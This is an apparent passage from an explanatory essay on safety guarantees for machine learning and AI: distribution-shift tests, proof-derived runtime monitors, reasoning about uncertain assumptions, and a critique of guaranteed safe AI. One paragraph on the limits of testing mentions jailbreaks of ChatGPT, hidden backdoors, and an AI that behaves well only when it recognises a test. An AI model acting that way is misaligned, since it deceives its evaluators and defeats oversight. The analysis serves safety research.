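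- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new inputs is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without the completeness condition, a program that always rejected would qualify. Acceptance is much more informative than a two-sample test that finds no difference, because the soundness condition directly guarantees accuracy on the new inputs.

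Suppose a machine fails whenever its temperature exceeds a fixed but unknown limit. In the training data, every run at 70 degrees or less succeeded and every run at 71 degrees or more failed, so the limit lies between 70 and 71. If only 1% of the new readings fall in this gap, any classifier that puts the limit there is right about at least 99% of the new readings, even if the machine now runs much hotter than before. If 30% of the new readings fall in the gap, the program rejects them.

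With many input variables, the limit becomes a flat boundary and the gap becomes the region where the plausible boundaries disagree. For more complicated rules, such as decision trees, the program compares the averages, variances and correlations of the old and new inputs, along with similar quantities that involve more variables at once. If these match closely enough, the program fits a polynomial to the training data and uses it as the classifier. The polynomial's error on the new inputs must then be close to its error on the old ones, because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, whose average depends only on the quantities the program compared.

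The program needs no labels for the new inputs, so it can reject them before anyone acts on a prediction. However, the proof typically requires the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that some assumption of this kind is probably unavoidable. Without one, an efficient method even for flat boundaries would also solve a learning problem that researchers have been unable to solve for decades. They avoid the need for such an assumption when the program can request labels for inputs it chooses during training.

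The same paper proves that, when nothing is assumed about the training inputs, any method that accepts or rejects a whole data set can be converted into one that rejects individual inputs. This is useful because a hospital would rather send a few unusual patients to a specialist than abandon the classifier. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends testable learning to some neural networks. The methods are still far from covering the large image classifiers in earlier sections, because those classifiers' training photographs don't follow a convenient distribution.

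Another assumption is that a single rule fits both the old and the new data. In practice no rule fits either perfectly. Researchers therefore use a quantity λ, the smallest sum of training error and new error that any one classifier in the chosen family can achieve. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard bound:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + λ + discrepancy

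The discrepancy measures how much more often the classifier disagrees with some other member of the family on the new inputs than on the old ones. It can be estimated without labels, though the calculation may take too long. Estimating λ generally requires labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no testable learning method can avoid a loss that grows with λ.

The guarantees can also be loose. Suppose nothing has changed and the best classifier in the family is wrong 5% of the time. The sum λ is then 10%, and the standard guarantee adds another 5% for the training error, so it allows an error rate of about 15%. Stavropoulos found a way to remove the extra training error, which lowers the figure to about 10%, but no method can remove λ.

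### ModelPlex, a monitor derived from the proof

The checks so far concern data. For physical machines, such as vehicles and pumps, the assumption to check is usually that the real machine behaves like the model in the safety proof. Smith complained in 1985 that there was no theory of how a model relates to the world. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns the model into a program that checks whether the machine's behavior matches it during the current run, though the paper does not supply the theory Smith found missing.

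Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres, the pipes carry at most 1 litre per second, and the controller measures the level and resets the flow at least every 10 seconds. In the model, the level changes exactly as fast as the controller orders. The tank is provably safe if the controller always chooses an inflow of at most

(100 − current level) / 10

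litres per second. At 95 litres, for example, it may choose up to 0.5.

ModelPlex uses the proof to derive three checks that can raise the alarm before the tank overflows. The simplest monitor would raise it only when the level exceeds 100 litres, after the tank has already overflowed.

The controller monitor checks each order against the rule before the order reaches the valve. If a neural network's order is for 0.8 litres per second at 95 litres, the monitor replaces the order with a safe one, such as closing the valve. This check always comes in time, because an order has no physical effect until it reaches the valve. Like the shields in reinforcement learning, the monitor works for a controller of any size.

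The model monitor compares the measured level with the level the model predicts. Suppose the tank contains 80 litres and the controller sets the inflow to 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds. The model predicts 85 litres. If the sensor shows 88, the valve may be letting in too much, and the monitor switches to a safe action before the tank overflows. If the same fault first appears at 95 litres, the level reaches 103, and the monitor detects the fault only after the tank has overflowed.

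The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this by leaving a margin for errors in the model. If the real flow can exceed the ordered flow by at most 0.1 litres per second, an order of 0.5 at 95 litres could bring the tank to 101, so the monitor allows at most 0.4. But if the valve lets in 0.3 litres per second more than ordered, the tank still overflows. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible unless someone can put a limit on how far the real system may depart from the model.

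*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) similarly distinguishes recoverable from unrecoverable violations. For example, a monitor can reject a bad command, but it cannot remove water that has already entered a tank.

ModelPlex generates the monitors automatically, along with a proof that they match the model. Mitsch and Platzer used it on models of cruise control, speed limits, trains and a ground robot as well as the tank. The monitor is itself a program and could contain errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore extended the proofs to the program that runs on the machine, and they tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs still depend on the physical surroundings matching the model, which the monitors check during the run.

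Recent work applies these monitors to learned controllers. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses them as shields for reinforcement learning. In its train example, a program could learn to drive quickly and comfortably, while the shield overrides it if it accelerates too close to the point where the train must stop. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) shows how small a monitor can be. For a car whose controller sets only its speed, the main condition is

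p + T · v > 0

where p is the car's position, v is the velocity the controller has chosen and T is the time until its next decision. The condition keeps the position above zero until then.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) deals with controllers whose safety argument depends on a second neural network. Its method checks the required conditions while the system runs, rather than verifying that network for every possible state beforehand, and can trigger a fail-safe response if a condition does not hold. This gives the operator less certainty, because a violation may not be discovered until the system is in use.

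*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) combines ModelPlex with the RSS rules for automated cars. The resulting monitor can reliably detect that the planner has violated a safe distance. It is less reliable at detecting worn brakes, because gentle braking does not reveal them. A prediction monitor with a large margin would help, but cars would have to keep the longer gaps that Koopman and colleagues calculated.

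### What data cannot settle

Measurements at a finite number of points cannot show that a function is smooth. Suppose an engineer tests a robot with its dial at settings 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 60 every time. These results fit a score that is 60 everywhere, but they also fit one that drops to 0 at setting 2.5 and returns to 60 at setting 3, which requires a slope of at least 120 points per unit. Testing more settings narrows the gaps, but a narrower and steeper drop could still fit inside each one.

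However, measurements can prove a slope limit wrong. If two neighbouring settings score 60 and 45 and the measurements are exact, the slope exceeds 10 somewhere between them. An engineer can therefore discard limits that are clearly too low.

Unlabelled data have a different limitation, which is that they cannot show whether the correct label for a given input has changed. Suppose a seal in the overheating machine wears out, so that the machine now fails above 60 degrees instead of 70.5. The distribution of temperatures has not changed, and 30% of them still lie between 60 and 70.5. Every test that uses only temperatures will pass, but the old classifier is now wrong 30% of the time. A million more temperature readings would not help, because their distribution is the same whether or not the seal is worn.

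In this example λ is 0.3, because for any single limit between 60 and 70.5, the error rates on the old and new data add up to 30%. The testable learning guarantee remains true, since it allows for an error that depends on λ, but the operator does not know that λ has risen. A few labelled failures at 65 degrees would reveal the worn seal. Stavropoulos cites work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues for the general result that learning from one source of data and predicting on another requires some assumption about how their labels are related.

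Correia and Louizos can bound the loss of coverage from unlabelled images. Their bound uses the range of scores across all possible labels, which must include the true label's score. When the classifier gives very different scores to different labels, that range is wide and the bound may be uninformative. They get better results from a narrower range, based partly on the classifier's own probabilities. This range requires the true scores to follow a certain pattern, which they found usually holds but cannot guarantee. The bound also averages over all coverage targets, so the loss at 90% could be larger than the average. They derive separate bounds for a single target but find them less useful for choosing weights.

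Past data also cannot show what an intelligent opponent will do next. A record of old attacks contains the changes that earlier attackers chose, often against other defences. Nobody could have predicted the lighting changes of the Shadow Attack from images with small pixel changes. Once a defender uses a new test, attackers who know about it can look for inputs that pass.

Monitoring while the system runs does not solve this problem. In the betting scheme above, each case can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so it takes at least 12 cases for the wealth to grow from 1 to 100, however strange they are. An attacker who needs to fool a classifier only once will have done so before then.

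Engineers can sometimes make an assumption true instead of testing it. If a factory photographs its products with its own camera in a locked room, its engineers have good reason to believe that nobody alters the images. Engineers running a website that accepts pictures from strangers can't justify that belief, however much past data they have.

### The assumptions behind the checks

Every check described here needs its own assumptions. A two-sample test needs independent samples, testable learning needs a small λ, and ModelPlex needs a limit on how far the machine can depart from the model. A sceptic could ask for a check of those assumptions, then a check of that check, and so on indefinitely, and might conclude that checking only replaces one unchecked assumption with another.

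*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that supports the sceptic. The paper studies programs that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and keep adjusting themselves as the true values arrive. An adjustment can make the forecasts worse, so monitoring the errors with a conformal test martingale seems sensible.

The monitor assumes that its error scores are exchangeable, but successive forecasts overlap. Each covers 96 values and shares 95 of them with the next. A single unusual value therefore raises many scores in a row, and the monitor's bets against exchangeability keep winning even though the data distribution has not changed.

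Han and colleagues measured the effect in simulations without any real change, setting the alarm so that at most 5% of runs should ever trigger it. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast covered new values, but in 58 or 59 when the forecasts overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee if the monitor evaluates the errors against the correct model, but the operator then gets far fewer scores and may wait much longer for a real alarm.

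The program's self-adjustments also hid real changes from its monitor. The program adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the errors of an unadjusted copy stayed high. The automatic response to a false alarm could also make the forecasts worse. An operator who trusted the monitor's 5% limit could have been worse off than one with no monitor.

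A check is useful if its assumptions are weaker than the assumption it replaces, or better supported by evidence, so the sceptic's argument goes too far. The original water-tank proof assumes that the flow is exactly as ordered, which is certainly false. The prediction monitor assumes only that the error is at most 0.1 litres per second, which an engineer can support with measurements of the valve. Similarly, Fiedler and colleagues replaced SafeOpt's unknown norm with a slope limit that an engineer may be able to derive from physics.

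The overlapping forecasts fail this test. The operator wanted to know whether the adjustments were making the forecasts worse, and could have found out by running an unadjusted copy of the program alongside and comparing the errors. The monitor instead relied on exchangeability, for which there was no evidence. When Han and colleagues compared the two directly under realistic conditions, the unadjusted program was better in 29 of 30 cases.

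A check also helps little if the same fault can make both the system and the check fail. Suppose the sensor in the water tank always reads 15 litres too low. When the controller adds 5 litres, the reading rises by 5 litres, so the model monitor detects no error. When the tank is full, the sensor reads 85 litres, and the controller and all three monitors rely on that reading. A float switch near the top of the tank would catch the error, because it does not use the sensor's reading.

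## How much confidence a proof supports when its assumptions are uncertain

Even good checks leave some doubt about a guarantee's assumptions, and the certified failure rate does not include that doubt. To include it, engineers can split the system's possible failures into two cases, depending on whether the assumptions A are all true or at least one is false:

P(failure) = P(failure if A is true) × P(A is true) + P(failure if A is false) × P(A is false)

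The certificate supplies only P(failure if A is true). Engineers have to estimate the rest.

Suppose a certificate limits a collision-avoidance system to one failure in a million encounters. Its engineers are 99% sure of the assumptions and think the system would fail in 5% of encounters if one were false. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, some 500 times the certified figure. Almost all of it comes from the case in which A is false. A stronger proof with a limit of one in a billion would therefore leave the total at about one in 2,000, whereas halving the doubt about the assumptions would halve it. So would a design that fails half as often when an assumption is false, such as a robot arm with more spare room in its box.

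If the doubtful assumption is a fixed fact about the design, the true failure rate is either one in a million or one in 20, and the engineers don't know which. Over a million encounters, they should expect either about one failure or about 50,000. The average rate of one in 2,000, or 500 failures per million encounters, is useful for comparing this risk with others, but it is a poor prediction.

Doubt about the assumptions matters much less when the guarantee is modest. Prediction sets with 90% coverage may miss the true answer up to 10% of the time even when the assumptions hold. A 1% chance that the data have changed enough to make the sets miss 60% of the time raises that limit only to 10.5%.

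### Flawed arguments about particle colliders

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied the two-case formula to scientific risk estimates, where A means "the argument is sound". Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

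Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Cokol and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. The range is only a rough guide to how often proofs about machine learning are flawed, because they are a different kind of argument.

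"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) distinguishes errors in the background theory, in the model and in the calculation. A program that checks proofs can catch most calculation errors but not gaps in the model. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

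Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists put the probability below two in a billion per year, reasoning from the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause throughout space. If each of the about 30 steps in their argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the published figure.

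In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety report's argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. But their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode therefore supports only part of the case against the report, since experts had overlooked a flaw but the report's conclusion could still be true.

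Ord and colleagues took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it unwise to assume such a low figure without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety study for the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰ would hardly change the total risk, because any realistic allowance for a flaw in the argument is far larger than either.

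### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that the 99% and the 5% in the collision-avoidance example are guesses, so the result looks more precise than it is. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and found examples that gave implausible results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

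One reply is to use bounds. The failure rate cannot exceed 100% when A is false, so engineers can assume the worst and drop the 5%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show that if an expert has a doubt x that the failure rate is below y, the probability of failure is at most

x + y − xy

This bound is hard to satisfy. An expert who wants to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, based on a belief that the rate is below one in 10,000, has to be 99.91% sure of that belief. To claim a rate of one in a million, the expert would have to put the chance of being wrong about the lower rate below one in a million.

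Another reply is to try a range of guesses and see whether the conclusion changes. The table shows the results for the system with a certified limit of one in a million.

| Chance that A is false | Total if the system then fails 1% of the time | Total if it fails 5% of the time | Total if it always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
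| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

The totals differ greatly, but every one is at least ten times the certified figure. With a 5% failure rate when A is false, the chance that A is false must be below one in 50,000 to add less than one in a million to the total risk. Anyone who uses the certified figure as the total risk therefore has to justify believing that A is very unlikely to be false. Leaving that chance out of the calculation is also a guess, because it treats the chance as zero.

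*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that anyone who has to make a decision must rely on rough probabilities, because doing nothing also has risks. This is right, but needing these estimates does not make them more accurate. They are more useful for identifying which assumption deserves more work than for giving a final number.

Doubts about individual assumptions also add up, because a proof needs all of them to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, analysed part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They expected such high confidence to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about future events.

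### What testing can add

Engineers can test the complete system to measure how often it fails, even if the proof's assumptions are false. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use.

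Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only reduce that to 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement did not help much. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

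Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that regulators nevertheless certify passenger aircraft, and that the aircraft's safety record justifies this. Regulators can do so because they have information besides the tests. A proof can be part of that information, and together with a modest number of tests it can support far more confidence than either alone.

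Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million but has no idea how high it might be otherwise. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure is about one in 100. Bishop and colleagues' method lowers this to about one in 26,000 after 100 failure-free trials, and to about two in a million after 3,700. Testing alone would take 1.5 million failure-free trials to give a 95% upper limit of two in a million. The worst-case probability falls quickly because the tests would probably have revealed a high failure rate, and a low one adds little to the risk.

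Testing can reveal a false assumption only if the assumption fails during the tests. For example, thousands of successful braking trials in summer do not show that a car can brake on ice.

### Gradual and abrupt loss

The two-case formula treats a slightly false assumption like a completely false one, but some theorems still give a weaker guarantee when an assumption is slightly false. In conformal prediction, for example, coverage falls by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions. Differential privacy also weakens by a known amount. If Anna contributed three records instead of one, and δ is zero, applying the definition three times replaces the factor e^ε with e^(3ε). For ε = 0.1 the factor rises from 1.1 to 1.35, but for ε = 2 it rises from 7 to 403.

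When a guarantee weakens gradually, engineers don't have to guess what happens if its assumption is false, because they can calculate a limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the data have shifted, by a distance of at most 0.05. For prediction sets with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the limit rises only to 10.05%. If the permitted rate is one in a million, however, the same chance of a shift raises the limit to about one in 2,000.

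Other guarantees stop applying as soon as an assumption fails. A bound propagation certificate that covers changes to an image of up to 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255. Randomized smoothing has both kinds of limit. In the earlier example, the label is certain only up to a distance of 1.16. The same formula shows that the class keeps at least 25% of the vote at a distance of 1.5, but that share is too small to guarantee the correct label.

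A model can also give an upper limit on the harm when its guarantee fails. In the earlier RSS example, a car assumed to brake at 6 m/s² kept a gap of 39 m. If it can manage only 5.9 m/s², the proof that it will not hit the car in front no longer applies. But the same equations show that any collision would be at no more than about 4 m/s (14 km/h), compared with 18 m/s if the car could brake at only 4 m/s².

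Butler and Finelli give an example of a much more abrupt change. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer uses the majority output. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the chance that at least two versions fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without the independence assumption, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

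### Layers that share an assumption

Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

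Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid part of this problem. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has a complex channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. The simple channel might be perfect, meaning that no design fault would ever make it fail.

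Engineers then estimate how often the complex channel fails and how likely the simple one is to be imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent fact about the simple channel, so it doesn't depend on whether the current situation is a hard one. Even if an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does,

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

With one in 1,000 for the complex channel and one in 100 for the simple one, the limit is one in 100,000.

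This calculation treats both probabilities as known, but evidence about one channel can cast doubt on the other. If the complex channel fails a test because engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the simple channel may have the same fault. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared cause makes both channels fail. Setting C at one in 100,000 doubles the total to about one in 50,000. Improving each channel's probability to one in 10,000 would lower their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay near one in 100,000 because of C.

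A learned controller with a proved monitor has a similar structure. The proof is evidence that the monitor is perfect, but a monitor can meet its specification and still do harm. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

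Shared assumptions can remove most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose two layers each have the figures from the collision-avoidance example, so that each fails about once in 2,000 encounters. If everything about them is independent, both fail together about once in four million. If they rely on the same assumption but otherwise fail independently, the chance is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025

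or one in 40,000, a hundred times worse. If the false assumption also makes them fail in the same encounters, the chance is one in 2,000, and the second layer has added almost nothing.

An Airbus A340 had this problem in 2005, when two of its engines ran out of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system relied on the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate alarm detected the low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed, so the same faulty health rating also disabled the alarm.

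*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems safe, comparing them on seven conditions under which they might fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would give no extra protection.

A second layer can still add confidence when its independence is in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim about a program that testing supports with 95% confidence and automated code analysis supports with 90%. If the two are independent, the 5% and 10% doubts multiply to 0.5%, giving 99.5% confidence. With only 90% confidence in independence, their formula gives 89.5%, which is less than testing alone provides. That seems too pessimistic, because adding the code analysis does not weaken the test results. Their lower bound for overlapping evidence is 95%, and using it for the 10% chance that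 independence fails would give about 99%.

The best remedy is to use layers of argument that depend on different assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this. Giddings and Mangano argue first that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that is also wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The evidence from the stars would still hold if the argument about evaporation were wrong.

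## The case for guaranteed safe AI, premise by premise

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want provable guarantees for systems far more general than a classifier or a drone, including systems clever enough to look for holes in their own safeguards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they build from three parts:

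- a world model, which describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which establishes how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose a household robot carries hot drinks. Its world model describes the rooms and how far a person could move in a second, and its specification forbids spilling hot liquid within a metre of anyone. The robot may act on a plan only if the verifier proves that the plan obeys this rule, or that the chance of breaking it is below, say, one in a million. As with shields in reinforcement learning, nobody needs to understand how the neural network makes the plans. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide what level of risk is acceptable, ideally after public deliberation.

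"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each part of its framework by how much safety they would give if they worked. A level in one column of the table is not equivalent to the same level in another column.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
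| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated attacks using inputs and outputs |
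| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts that people audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
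| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can use models at different levels, such as a very rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. By this ranking, a bound propagation certificate for an image classifier has a level 9 verifier but only a level 3 specification.

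### The case against relying on tests

AI companies mostly judge their models by testing them, which includes paying people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the input that triggers it. A capable AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

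Test results also apply only while conditions stay the same. If an automated car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but only if other people keep driving as they did during the test. People may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This drop is good evidence that theory helps, but weaker evidence that proofs would work for an AI that might be hostile. Bridges have generous safety margins, and their materials don't adapt to exploit mistakes in the engineer's calculations. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every design rule and still bring it down by using something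 the rules don't cover.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to keep testing as part of a portfolio in which tests that require few resources provide some protection now while researchers work on stronger guarantees.

### "The only path"

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. In this plan, powerful computers would run only programs that came with a machine-checkable proof of safety. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would have similar locks. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone, the machine at each stage would not work without a proof of safety.

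Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in such a system would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached.

Their argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, anything true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

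This is correct for a computer that is fully described and cut off from the world, because one could in principle follow it through all its states and find either a violation or a proof. But a memory of only 300 bits already has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof may exist that nobody can find. The argument is weaker still for a drone outdoors, because the axioms describe its surroundings only roughly. If they allow winds stronger than any that occur, there may be no proof for a drone that is in fact safe. They may also leave out birds, in which case a bird could bring down a drone that had been proved safe. A missing proof therefore shows only that the description permits a failure.

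Both versions of the plan rest on four premises:

1. Someone can build an adequate world model.
2. Someone can specify harm.
3. Someone, or some AI, can find the proof, and people can check it.
4. The deployed system matches the one in the proof.

### Building the world model

The premise about the world model failed at Thule, in the supply-chain models during the pandemic, and in driving rules on ice. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem, since its supporters now have to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling (listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would).

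DNA screening shows how hard the modelling can be. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Predicting from first principles what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the person. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an illness lasts longer than 20 minutes. Even if computers became a million times faster, they would have to become another 36 million times faster to account for the number of cells alone.

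Some supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Even if that is true, a prediction also needs data about the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

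For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what to model. A user might keep an answer private, read it out in a speech or post it to millions of people, and whether it misleads anyone depends on who sees it and what they already believe.

The best reply to these objections is that an over-approximation is enough, as it was for the drone's shield, and engineers can sometimes work one out without a full simulation. Take a 1 kg weight on a spring with a stiffness k of 100 newtons per metre. If the energy E of its motion is 0.5 joules, the weight can never be further from its resting point than

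√(2E/k) = 0.1 m

This holds for all time as long as nothing adds energy, and the proof requires no simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in a similar way. The household robot's model could allow a person to walk in any direction up to a certain speed, and the verifier would check the plan against every such movement.

This works well where a simple physical limit prevents the harm. It works badly for a chatbot, because a world model that allows for any reaction to a message also allows for a disastrous reaction to a harmless one. The verifier would then have to block every message, which is even more restrictive than making a car stay 727 m behind the one in front.

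Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, just as they have to estimate P(A is false) in the two-case formula.

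They also reply, more generally, that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test whose designers never stated their assumptions. It also partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because moving the problem from the AI to the world model is worthwhile if the world model is easier to check. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. It is much less obvious whether a hospital or an economy is simpler than the AI that helps to run it.

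The other reply is that an AI could only threaten humanity by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI could succeed with an accurate model of one route to its goal, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route the AI could take. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

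### Keeping several theories at once

Engineers who are unsure which world model is right can keep several. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory that fits all the evidence, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the most worried member puts the chance of harm from an action at 2%, the true chance cannot be higher, because the member with the correct theory gave an estimate of 2% or less.

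In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it:

posterior probability ∝ prior probability × probability of the data under the theory

The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory i if

posterior of i ≥ α × (posterior of i + posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

where α is a small number. The guarantee is then

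true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

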